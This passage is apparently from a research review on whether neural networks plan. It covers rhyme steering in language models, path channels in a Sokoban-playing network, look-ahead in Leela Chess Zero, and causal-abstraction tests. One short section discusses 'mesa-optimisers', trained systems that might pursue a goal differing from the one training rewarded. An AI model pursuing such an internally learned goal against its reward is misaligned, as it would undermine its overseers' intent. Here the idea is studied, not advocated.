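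Maar and colleagues did rule out a narrower version of this explanation, in which all the words in a rhyme family end in the same token and steering simply swaps that token. At least half of the rhyming words were single tokens in every model family, and restricting the tests to those words barely changed the results. Steering could still have changed the model's representation of the whole word.

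The effects of edits at the line break are harder to explain by learned association, because the original word stays in place. In Maar and colleagues' tests, these edits had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui also found an effect in Gemma-3-27B. In both models, the regeneration results were similar to those from steering at the last word.

Gemma-2-9B also has a feature for the "-ight" sound that is active on the rhyming word and on the line break after the first line, but not on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. So the model seems to carry the sound forward to where the next line begins, though this does not mean it has chosen a word.

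The evidence from smaller models fits improvisation better than planning. Jacopin took pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyming word of the line before the break, and replaced all of Gemma-2-2B's activations at the line break with those from the other prompt. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Nainani and colleagues also concluded in favor of improvisation, based on a single couplet.

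In question answering, the target does not appear in the prompt. Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale", usually at the last word of the question. The choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. But they computed the steering vectors from questions about elephants and questions about whales, so the edit could have changed what the question seemed to be about.

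They also gave Gemma-3-27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by the start of an answer, "Now there". In this example, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the team added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". Steering must therefore have done more than change the verb, but it might have changed how the model processed the numbers in the question. It also worked unusually well in this example. Across the test set, it produced the target number in 9% of cases in one direction and none in the other.

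The "accountant" result is the hardest to explain as a change in how the model read the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen edited features for a word that was not in the prompt, and the choice of article depends on that exact word. A description of someone who represents clients in court fits both "a lawyer" and "an attorney", so its meaning alone cannot determine the article. A useful further test would be to boost "lawyer" and then "attorney" on such a prompt. If the article changed to match each word, a different reading of the description could not be the reason.

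### Why the verdicts differ

| | Models | Place of the couplet edit | Evidence that earlier words adapt | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier token | Suppression changes the words and removes the target | Improvisation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break | The second line alone leads to the rhyme more often than chance | Planning in every model |
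| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | The steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |

Model size explains some of the disagreement. The model judged to be improvising has about 2 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with scale. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues studied one of the same models as Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 14B, and drew a conclusion more favourable to planning.

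The definitions also differ in strictness. Nainani and colleagues require a feature that favours one particular future token, so a model that stored only the sound of a rhyme could fail their test. Maar and colleagues accept any word with the right sound. They also chose the layer and position where steering worked best in each model, and that position was usually the last word of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen also edited the rhyme features at the end of that line, so the deflationary reading weakens their evidence for forward planning in couplets too.

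The same steering formula may not steer every model equally strongly. Jacopin measured the length of the steering vectors before multiplication and got 4.0 in a small Llama model, 11.5 in a larger one and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B. Some of this variation may reflect differences in the normal size of each model's activations, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable.

The most important difference is how the researchers measured adaptation. A comparison with chance can detect slight preparation, but a shared topic can also produce an above-chance result. Hanna and Ameisen removed much of that problem by comparing two second lines for the same first line, and they found little sign of preparation. Their result is better evidence on whether models adapt a whole line to its rhyme, but it covers only Qwen-3 models, in which the line break seems to have little influence on the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B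 would be a better candidate for the same comparison, with the edit made at the line break so that the original rhyming word stays unchanged.

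## Editing and reverse-engineering plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have been able to study planning in more detail in a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, because a route through a puzzle is easier to check than a line of verse. Every move either belongs to the route or doesn't, whereas many different words could lead to the same rhyme, so it takes statistics to judge whether a line prepares for it.

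The network plays a version of Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner can never be moved. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

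### Extra thinking time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error. The networks earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a small amount for every step. Earlier researchers had often given such networks a model of the game or a structure that mirrored a known planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan without either.

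The main design was a recurrent network, which carries its internal state over from one move to the next. This state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates each square's numbers mostly from those of neighbouring squares. Three layers do this in turn, and the network runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick".

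After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without memory solved 96%, and a recurrent network whose state did not follow the layout of the board solved 74%. Three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

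Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. They expect a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board and the weights stayed the same, so the network gained only computation. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped state, did not improve.

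A lookup table of moves could not benefit from standing still, because it would always give the same move for the same position. A network that combines many heuristics over several rounds of computation might benefit, so the result is evidence against simple lookup but not against learned rules in general.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network to find out how it uses extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while more than sixteen helped slightly less. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. In one of these levels, without extra time, it blocked box B's path while trying to push box A to its target. With six extra thinking steps,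 it moved A to its target by a route that left room for B.

The network also stalls on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching any boxes, even though every step lowers its score. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The team then trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent stalling stayed about the same. Most of the circling therefore seems to gain the network time to think, which training apparently rewarded because it prevents mistakes that would lose more points.

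### Reading routes from the network's state

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. It did far better than a probe given what was on the board at that square, and adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores information about a square's future in the part of its state that corresponds to that square. The probes' answers for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Most mistakes were about how the agent would walk between pushes, and the network nearly always corrected them later.

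The routes also improved with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the routes matched its later actions more closely as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the routes improved faster while their agent was walking in circles than at comparable moments in other levels.

Bush and colleagues then saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Extra thinking time reliably helped only the copies whose routes the probes could read well. This correlation might simply reflect general progress in training, but it is also what we would expect if extra time helps by improving the routes.

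Some of the early routes were impossible, and the network replaced them. In one hand-made level, the first route sent a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got behind it to push it further or reached another box. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and the network later redirected one.

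These changes look like evaluation, the hardest condition in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. But the team picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects such mistakes. It doesn't always correct them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which their network kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

### Making the agent take the longer route

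To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them by steering. At a given square, they added to the network's activations the direction a probe had learned for an answer such as "never" or "down".

The team built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the unedited agent took the short one. In one set, the agent chose between routes for walking to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent chose a route for pushing the fourth. For each set, the team made 25 layouts by hand, then rotated and mirrored them to make 200 levels.

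The team added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction at one square to start the agent or the box along the long route. They left the rest of the long route unedited. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
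|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. Any large disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe directions still worked much better, especially in the third layer.

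The agent completed the whole long route even though the edit specified only its beginning. Changing one entry in the maze table has no such effect. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the route that the probes decoded from the network also switched to the long one. This is good evidence of a coherent change after an edit.

This experiment is weaker evidence of counterfactual consistency. Each level offered only two routes, so a learned rule such as "if the short route is closed, take the other" might have produced the same result.

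Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels, trying to change individual moves in about 24,000 cases. They used a more precise edit that raised the score for the chosen direction to a set value and reduced the scores for the other directions to zero. Box edits worked 49.3% of the time and agent edits 7.1%. Many of the failed box edits would have trapped the box. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any worked without obviously trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

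The network also tended to abandon a poor route once the edits stopped. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an edited route for four steps and then switched to a shorter one. A planner that keeps checking its route would do this. But the edits applied only to the square the box or agent was on at the time, so the rest of the network's state may have outweighed them.

### Channels that store the path

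Probes and edits show what information a network holds and uses, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study to find out how it computes this information.

The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The team inspected all of them and found 20 that each represent box pushes in a single direction. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right. Another 10 channels do the same for the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the targets, eight pick out the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

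A route in this form is stored as directions on the squares of the board. Following it means looking up the direction on the box's square, moving the box, and repeating this on the new square. This would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids the problem by storing moves more than about ten steps ahead in separate long-term channels. After the agent makes the earlier push, the later one moves into the short-term channels.

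### How routes grow, retreat and compete

The team then examined the network's kernels, small blocks of weights that determine how the numbers on and around a square affect that square's next value. The network applies the same kernels at every square.

The network builds routes from both ends. Kernels that take the board as input raise the path channels next to boxes and targets, and other kernels then extend the routes one square at a time. If "box right" is high on one square, one kernel raises it on the square to the right, which extends the route from the box toward the target. Another raises it on the square to the left, which extends the route from the target back toward the box. Weaker kernels connect one direction to another, so a route can turn but tends to go straight where it can.

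Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels, which keep routes from running through the obstacles. The kernels that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase it. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on each square, so only the strongest direction remains active.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level in which a box had to reach a target below it and to its right, with open floor between them. The box could go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes were equally long. During the first step, both routes were visible in the channels, and "down" and "right" had similar values on the box's square.

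A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how the tie breaks. In each round, a direction keeps a multiple of its own value and loses half of the other's:

new down = 1.2 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.1 × right − 0.5 × down

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.17 |

A slight advantage for "down" is enough to eliminate "right". The real network also favors "down", because its "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than its "right" channels. It settled on a route during its second step. When the team set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active, just as both values would stay positive in the calculation without the subtractions.

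Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how the network abandons a blocked route. On a 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target passed a junction and ran into a wall. Negative activations spread from the wall back to the junction, and a different branch then grew until it met the route from the box. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network produced a route through the wall.

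The team repeated this edit on many similar cases from 512 levels. Forcing the number positive protected the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because those channels also contain negative numbers for other reasons, including the competition between directions.

### Removing and editing the channels

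If the path channels store the plan, erasing them should do more damage than erasing the other channels. At every step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The network could still react to the board, but without the information that group had stored.

Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%. The network still solved some levels without any stored path, perhaps because it could rebuild enough of a route before each move.

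The team then edited the channels to change the agent's next action. They tested this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with the more favorable figures for the 2024 probes.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
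| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the network's output. The path channels' advantage over the probe is much clearer for the agent's own moves than for boxes, where it is small and the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that correlate with the route but don't affect it. Other researchers have likewise found that the information a probe can read from a language model isn't always information the model uses.

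These scores count single actions, so they mainly confirm that the team labelled the channels correctly. Bush and colleagues' two-route levels are a better test of whether an edit changes a whole route.

### Unfamiliar and larger levels

The network also builds routes in levels very unlike those it trained on. Bush and colleagues showed it boards with five or six boxes, boards where a new wall appeared partway through, and boards without an agent. In their examples, it still connected boxes to targets, even with no agent to push them. On some of the boards without an agent, however, the routes later disappeared, and the team could not explain why.

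The last part of the network accepts only boards of the training size, ten by ten including the outer walls. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part with probes that read the next move from the network's state, so that it could play larger boards. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. It also solved simple zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed on all larger ones, no matter how much thinking time it had.

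The 2025 study traced such failures to the kernels, which slightly weaken a route each time they extend it. On a large board, the route therefore fades after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels that maintain and extend the network's state by multiplying them by a constant. Without retraining, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the blocked route.

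Taufeeque and colleagues give this constant as 1.4 in their main text, but report in their appendix that 1.2 solved the 40-by-40 level and that 1.4 left the route stuck in a loop. Even with the repair, routes fade again on much larger boards.

The team used the account of the weights to diagnose a failure and then fix it, which is some of the best evidence that the account is correct. The result is also hard to explain by stored sequences of moves, because the board had sixteen times the area of any in training. However, the network reuses rules across squares partly because its design forces it to apply the same kernels everywhere. Training determined only what those kernels do.

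In all of these tests, the goal was still to put boxes on targets. They show that the network can handle unfamiliar boards, but the tests of changed goals were done on other networks.

### Search or refinement by heuristics

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting each one's outcome and choosing the plan with the highest value. They had found no value attached to each plan and no sign of several plans competing at once. The thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The rest of their evidence was consistent with search, but also with a network that uses heuristics to refine a single plan.

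The later study fills part of this gap by showing that two routes exist at the same time in the two-route level and that the network has a mechanism for choosing between them. The weights are also evidence against multi-step rules that store whole sequences of moves, because the kernels build routes one square at a time and can erase them. The mechanism resembles the maze planner made of nine identical rules.

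However, the network evaluates plans more crudely than an ordinary search algorithm does. To see whether it prefers short routes, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square one. They set the network's starting state so that each route was missing only two squares. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was still missing two.

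The network therefore seems to predict whether a route is possible without estimating or comparing the lengths of routes. It keeps the route that connects first or most strongly, which is usually a shorter one because shorter routes take less time to grow.

The network meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions in a modest form, since it forms routes, discards many that would not work, and acts on those that remain. If planning means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, the evidence that this network plans is strong. Whether it also searches depends on how much a system must evaluate possible routes for the process to count as search.

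### Whether the network is a learned optimiser

Some AI safety researchers worry about "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that use their own internal reasoning to pursue a goal, which might differ from the one that training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network proves that such systems exist. They cite its planning process and the numbers in its path channels, which they regard as a learned measure of value. This measure differs harmlessly from the reward, because training penalised every step but the numbers do not reflect the length of a route.

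The evidence for the planning process is good, but the evidence for a learned measure of value is weaker. The proposed measure ignores cost and depends on which route connects first. It may differ from the reward because it is a by-product of how routes grow, rather than a quantity the network maximises. The team also found no separate score for how well a complete plan achieves the goal. Probes in the 2024 study could read the network's estimate of its future reward, but they probably just measured the number of squares the agent would step on.

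The network can fairly be called a "learned optimiser" if that means a system that builds and discards routes until one reaches a target, but the term is an overstatement if it requires the system to compare plans against an objective that it represents. One test of the stronger claim would be to edit the network's state so that it marks an ordinary floor square as a target, while blocking the kernels that read the real targets directly from the board. If the network then built routes backward from that square, and selected among them and retracted them as usual, it would be using its own representation of the goal.

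### One game and a partial account

The description of the weights is unusually detailed but incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

The team checked its findings about channels and kernels, but not its ablations or edits, on four more networks of the same design, each trained separately. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each network. The method is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the team's hand-assigned labels. All four networks had kernels that extend routes, and most showed the expected competition between directions.

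Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested AI research agents by giving them a trained Sokoban network, but no web access, and asking whether the network forms plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of eleven findings from Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung co-wrote. They did better at probing the network than at editing it, and they missed that its routes grow from both ends. The experiment shows that others can rediscover many of the results from the network itself, but it adds no evidence about other game-playing networks.

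There is less evidence for other designs and games. In the 2024 study, a probe could read future box pushes from a network without memory about as well as from the recurrent one. The routes in the network without memory improved from layer to layer but not from move to move, because it started afresh on each move. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Nobody has described the weights of these networks in similar detail, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer might learn an entirely different algorithm.

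## Swapping activations between positions in a chess network

The Sokoban network refines its routes over many rounds of computation, whereas a chess network that picks each move in a single pass goes through its fixed stack of layers only once. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines such a network with an external search through possible continuations. Researchers have switched off the search to test whether the network looks ahead by itself.

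Even without the search, a slightly smaller version of the network reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so it may have reached this strength by learning to look ahead, or only by learning to recognise positions in which a search would favour a particular move.

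*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes look-ahead from search. A network looks ahead if it both represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. To search, it must also compare different lines of play.

### Hard puzzles and their altered twins

Leela's network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention passes information between them. It scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

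The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded any puzzle in which a tiny 390,000-parameter network assigned one of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%, because simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required Leela to assign each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore apply to unusually tactical positions that Leela solves, not to its play in general.

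In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

The team also paired each puzzle with a similar position in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network's output for that move. From these, they chose the one that changed the tiny network's overall output least. The difference between the two positions therefore has a large effect on Leela's output but little effect on that of a network with simpler rules.

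The team then used activation patching. They replaced the network's activations with those from the twin position, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move.

### The landing square of the third move

In the example, the swap mattered most at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ at h6 and the score for the knight's move depends on g6. But h4 is the same on both boards, and it matters only because the rook, not the knight, will move there later.

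The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, swapping the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%. Swapping activations on the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious.

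One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the square where the third move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and the network has about 1.5 million such weights. Zeroing the single weight that links these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so Leela probably has other ways to pass on this information.

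The team found 78 other heads that each mostly link squares one type of piece (a knight, bishop or rook) could travel between. They stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that piece's landing square, except for the link back to the square it would come from. In the rook example, Leela could then still represent the move to h4, but those heads could not pass on the information that a rook there attacks the king. Among puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

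This is the study's best evidence that Leela predicts what a future move would achieve, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. But these heads probably also do simpler things, such as identifying which squares a piece already attacks.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square. For every square y, it computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

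where h_y is the activations on that square, h_t is the activations on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c come from training. The highest-scoring square was the right one in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy is a weak control, however. A trained network might represent that a rook can reach h4 and that the king has no escape, and a probe could combine these facts even if the network did not. Probing the tiny network, which fails these puzzles, would be a harder test.

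The probe and the swaps together are strong evidence that Leela represents the third move in these puzzles. The swaps also show that Leela's choice of move depends on information stored at the third move's landing square.

### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes became less accurate the further ahead the move was, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Swapping activations on the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle, but the effect for the seventh move was small.

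The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The third move's landing square mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to another square. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player's third move recaptured the piece the opponent had just moved. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The reply landed on the same square in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, so their averages mostly describe sacrifices.

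Cruz found the same ranking of puzzle types for the fifth move, and to some extent for the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, which is evidence against the network having a separate rule for each distance. But that head had most of its effect in lines that ended in checkmate, and a different head was more active in other lines, so the mechanism is not fully general. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

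Cruz tested for search in positions where Leela gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30%, with a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these and the other conditions. Cruz then swapped activations on the landing square of the third move in one line. This often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

A network could behave this way whether it compared the two lines or scored each separately. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. The layer-12 head also seemed to process the two lines independently. The experiment is good evidence that Leela represents later moves in more than one line, but weak evidence that it searches. The groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 in each.

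A better test would compare the score of the untouched line's first move with the score of a move in neither line. If the first score rose relative to the second when the competing line failed, one line would be affecting the other inside the network. In the Sokoban network, researchers found this kind of competition between routes in the weights.

### Patterns that span several moves

Critics of the look-ahead interpretation argue that Leela has learned multi-move patterns, a form of the multi-step rules that offer an alternative explanation to planning. One pattern might recommend moving the knight to g6 when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would add exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 could retreat to h6 and block the check.

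A pattern like this also depends on whether h4 is available to the rook. Swapping the activations at h4 would disrupt it just as it would disrupt a calculation, so the critics say these methods cannot separate the two even in principle. The two should differ in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had included the bishop's block, a network relying on the pattern would still favor the knight move, whereas one that worked through the line could discover the block.

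Defenders reply that there is no sharp boundary between a learned rule and look-ahead. A rule might cover only these exact squares, or also their mirror image, or any position in which a pawn can't safely recapture. The broader the rule, the harder it is to distinguish from look-ahead. The heads that follow piece movements operate in many kinds of position, which is evidence that the network's mechanism is fairly broad.

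One critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and are meant to be hard to guess. The network chose the right move in slightly more than half of 1,895 problems with a single winning move. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although it should have done worse on them if it had calculated the checkmates. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed, regardless of their length. If it had calculated the mates it solved, it should have rated its chances on them highly.

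This is good evidence that Leela often picks the right first move without having worked out the mate. It is weaker evidence about the positions Jenner and colleagues studied, because they had removed puzzles in which the tiny network favoured the right move, which also removed many lucky guesses. In the remaining puzzles, their interventions also lowered Leela's estimated chance of winning, so that estimate must depend on some of the same information about later moves.

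Both sets of results fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and looks ahead in some tactical positions. The critic accepts that such a mixture is possible, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A proposed training experiment could distinguish planning from learned association more clearly. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but the checkmate examples would leave out one type of mate that the move examples included. A network that looked ahead could still recognise the omitted mate by following its own moves to the end, while one that relied on patterns would never have learned to connect that type of position with checkmate. The omitted type would have to be broad, since a network might otherwise generalise from similar mates.

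### Solutions that the network abandons

Even if Leela does look ahead, it may not play the move that look-ahead favours. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela would choose at each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Using filters close to those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate.

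In one chess position, the winning move was a rook sacrifice. Its probability was 88% after layer 10, 61% after layer 13, and only 12% in the final output. The final output favoured a safer rook move.

An early layer's preference for the solution does not show that look-ahead found it. Earlier layers tend to favour captures and checks, and most of the forgotten solutions are captures, checks or both. The network already preferred the rook sacrifice at layer 4, long before the layer-12 head could have carried back information from a later move.

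Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier interventions. Swapping activations on the landing squares of later moves again had unusually large effects. Ablating the same weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead apparently still worked, but something later in the network outweighed it.

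The team suspected a learned preference for safe play. They used measures from an older chess engine, such as king safety, to describe the moves each layer favoured. Late layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the team steered layer 13 against the preference for reducing threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Some of this gain may not come from look-ahead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, so any push towards bolder moves should help solve them. In a more general set of puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, and this higher rate suggests that it often let the network output a solution it had already computed.

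Training does not seem to have taught Leela to reject these solutions specifically. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average. Such positions probably never came up in training, and Leela probably applied to them a caution that works well in ordinary games.

This makes the usual inference from mechanism to behaviour unreliable. A researcher could find look-ahead in Leela, confirm by intervention that it affects the scores, and still be wrong to predict that the network will play the checkmate it represents. The 2024 study could not have revealed this problem, because it included only puzzles that Leela solved. A missed checkmate also does not show that look-ahead was absent. Leela does use future moves, but they are one of several influences on the score, and the others can outweigh them.

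The forgotten puzzles are also evidence against the claim that Leela searches. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the team applied it to the positions after the right move and after the move Leela had chosen, the estimate was higher for the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the rook example, the estimate was 4.5% before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. A network that compared its candidate moves in this way would have solved nearly all of these puzzles.

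## Consistency across many edits, and how an edit can mislead

A single edit that sends a network to a new goal is weak evidence of planning, because a learned response or a general disturbance could have had the same effect. A set of edits is much stronger evidence if it includes cases where these explanations predict different results from planning.

### A planner written as a small causal model

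*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers first write the algorithm as a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. They then match each variable to a part of the network, make the same change to a variable and its matching part, and check whether the causal model and the network give the same output. If the outputs match after every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct under intervention.

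Suppose researchers hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then the third. While the network processes 1, 2 and 3, they replace the activations they think hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the activations held the final total instead, it would answer 15, and if they played no part, it would still answer 6.

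This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's / all swaps tried

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT, an early language model, that judged how sentences containing words such as "every" and "no" relate logically. The model was right 88% of the time, and the swaps showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm from formal logic. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

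The causal model for the maze planner has two rules:

target = location of the food

route = shortest path from the starting square to the target

### Twenty swaps in the maze

The food can appear at either bend or at the top of either corridor. Each of these four targets can be paired with any of the five other squares as a starting point, which makes 20 cases. In each case, the researcher runs the agent with food at the top of the corridor opposite the new target, then replaces the part of the agent's state that supposedly holds the target with the same part from a run with food at the new target. A planner that stored its target somewhere else would be unaffected by the swap and score zero.

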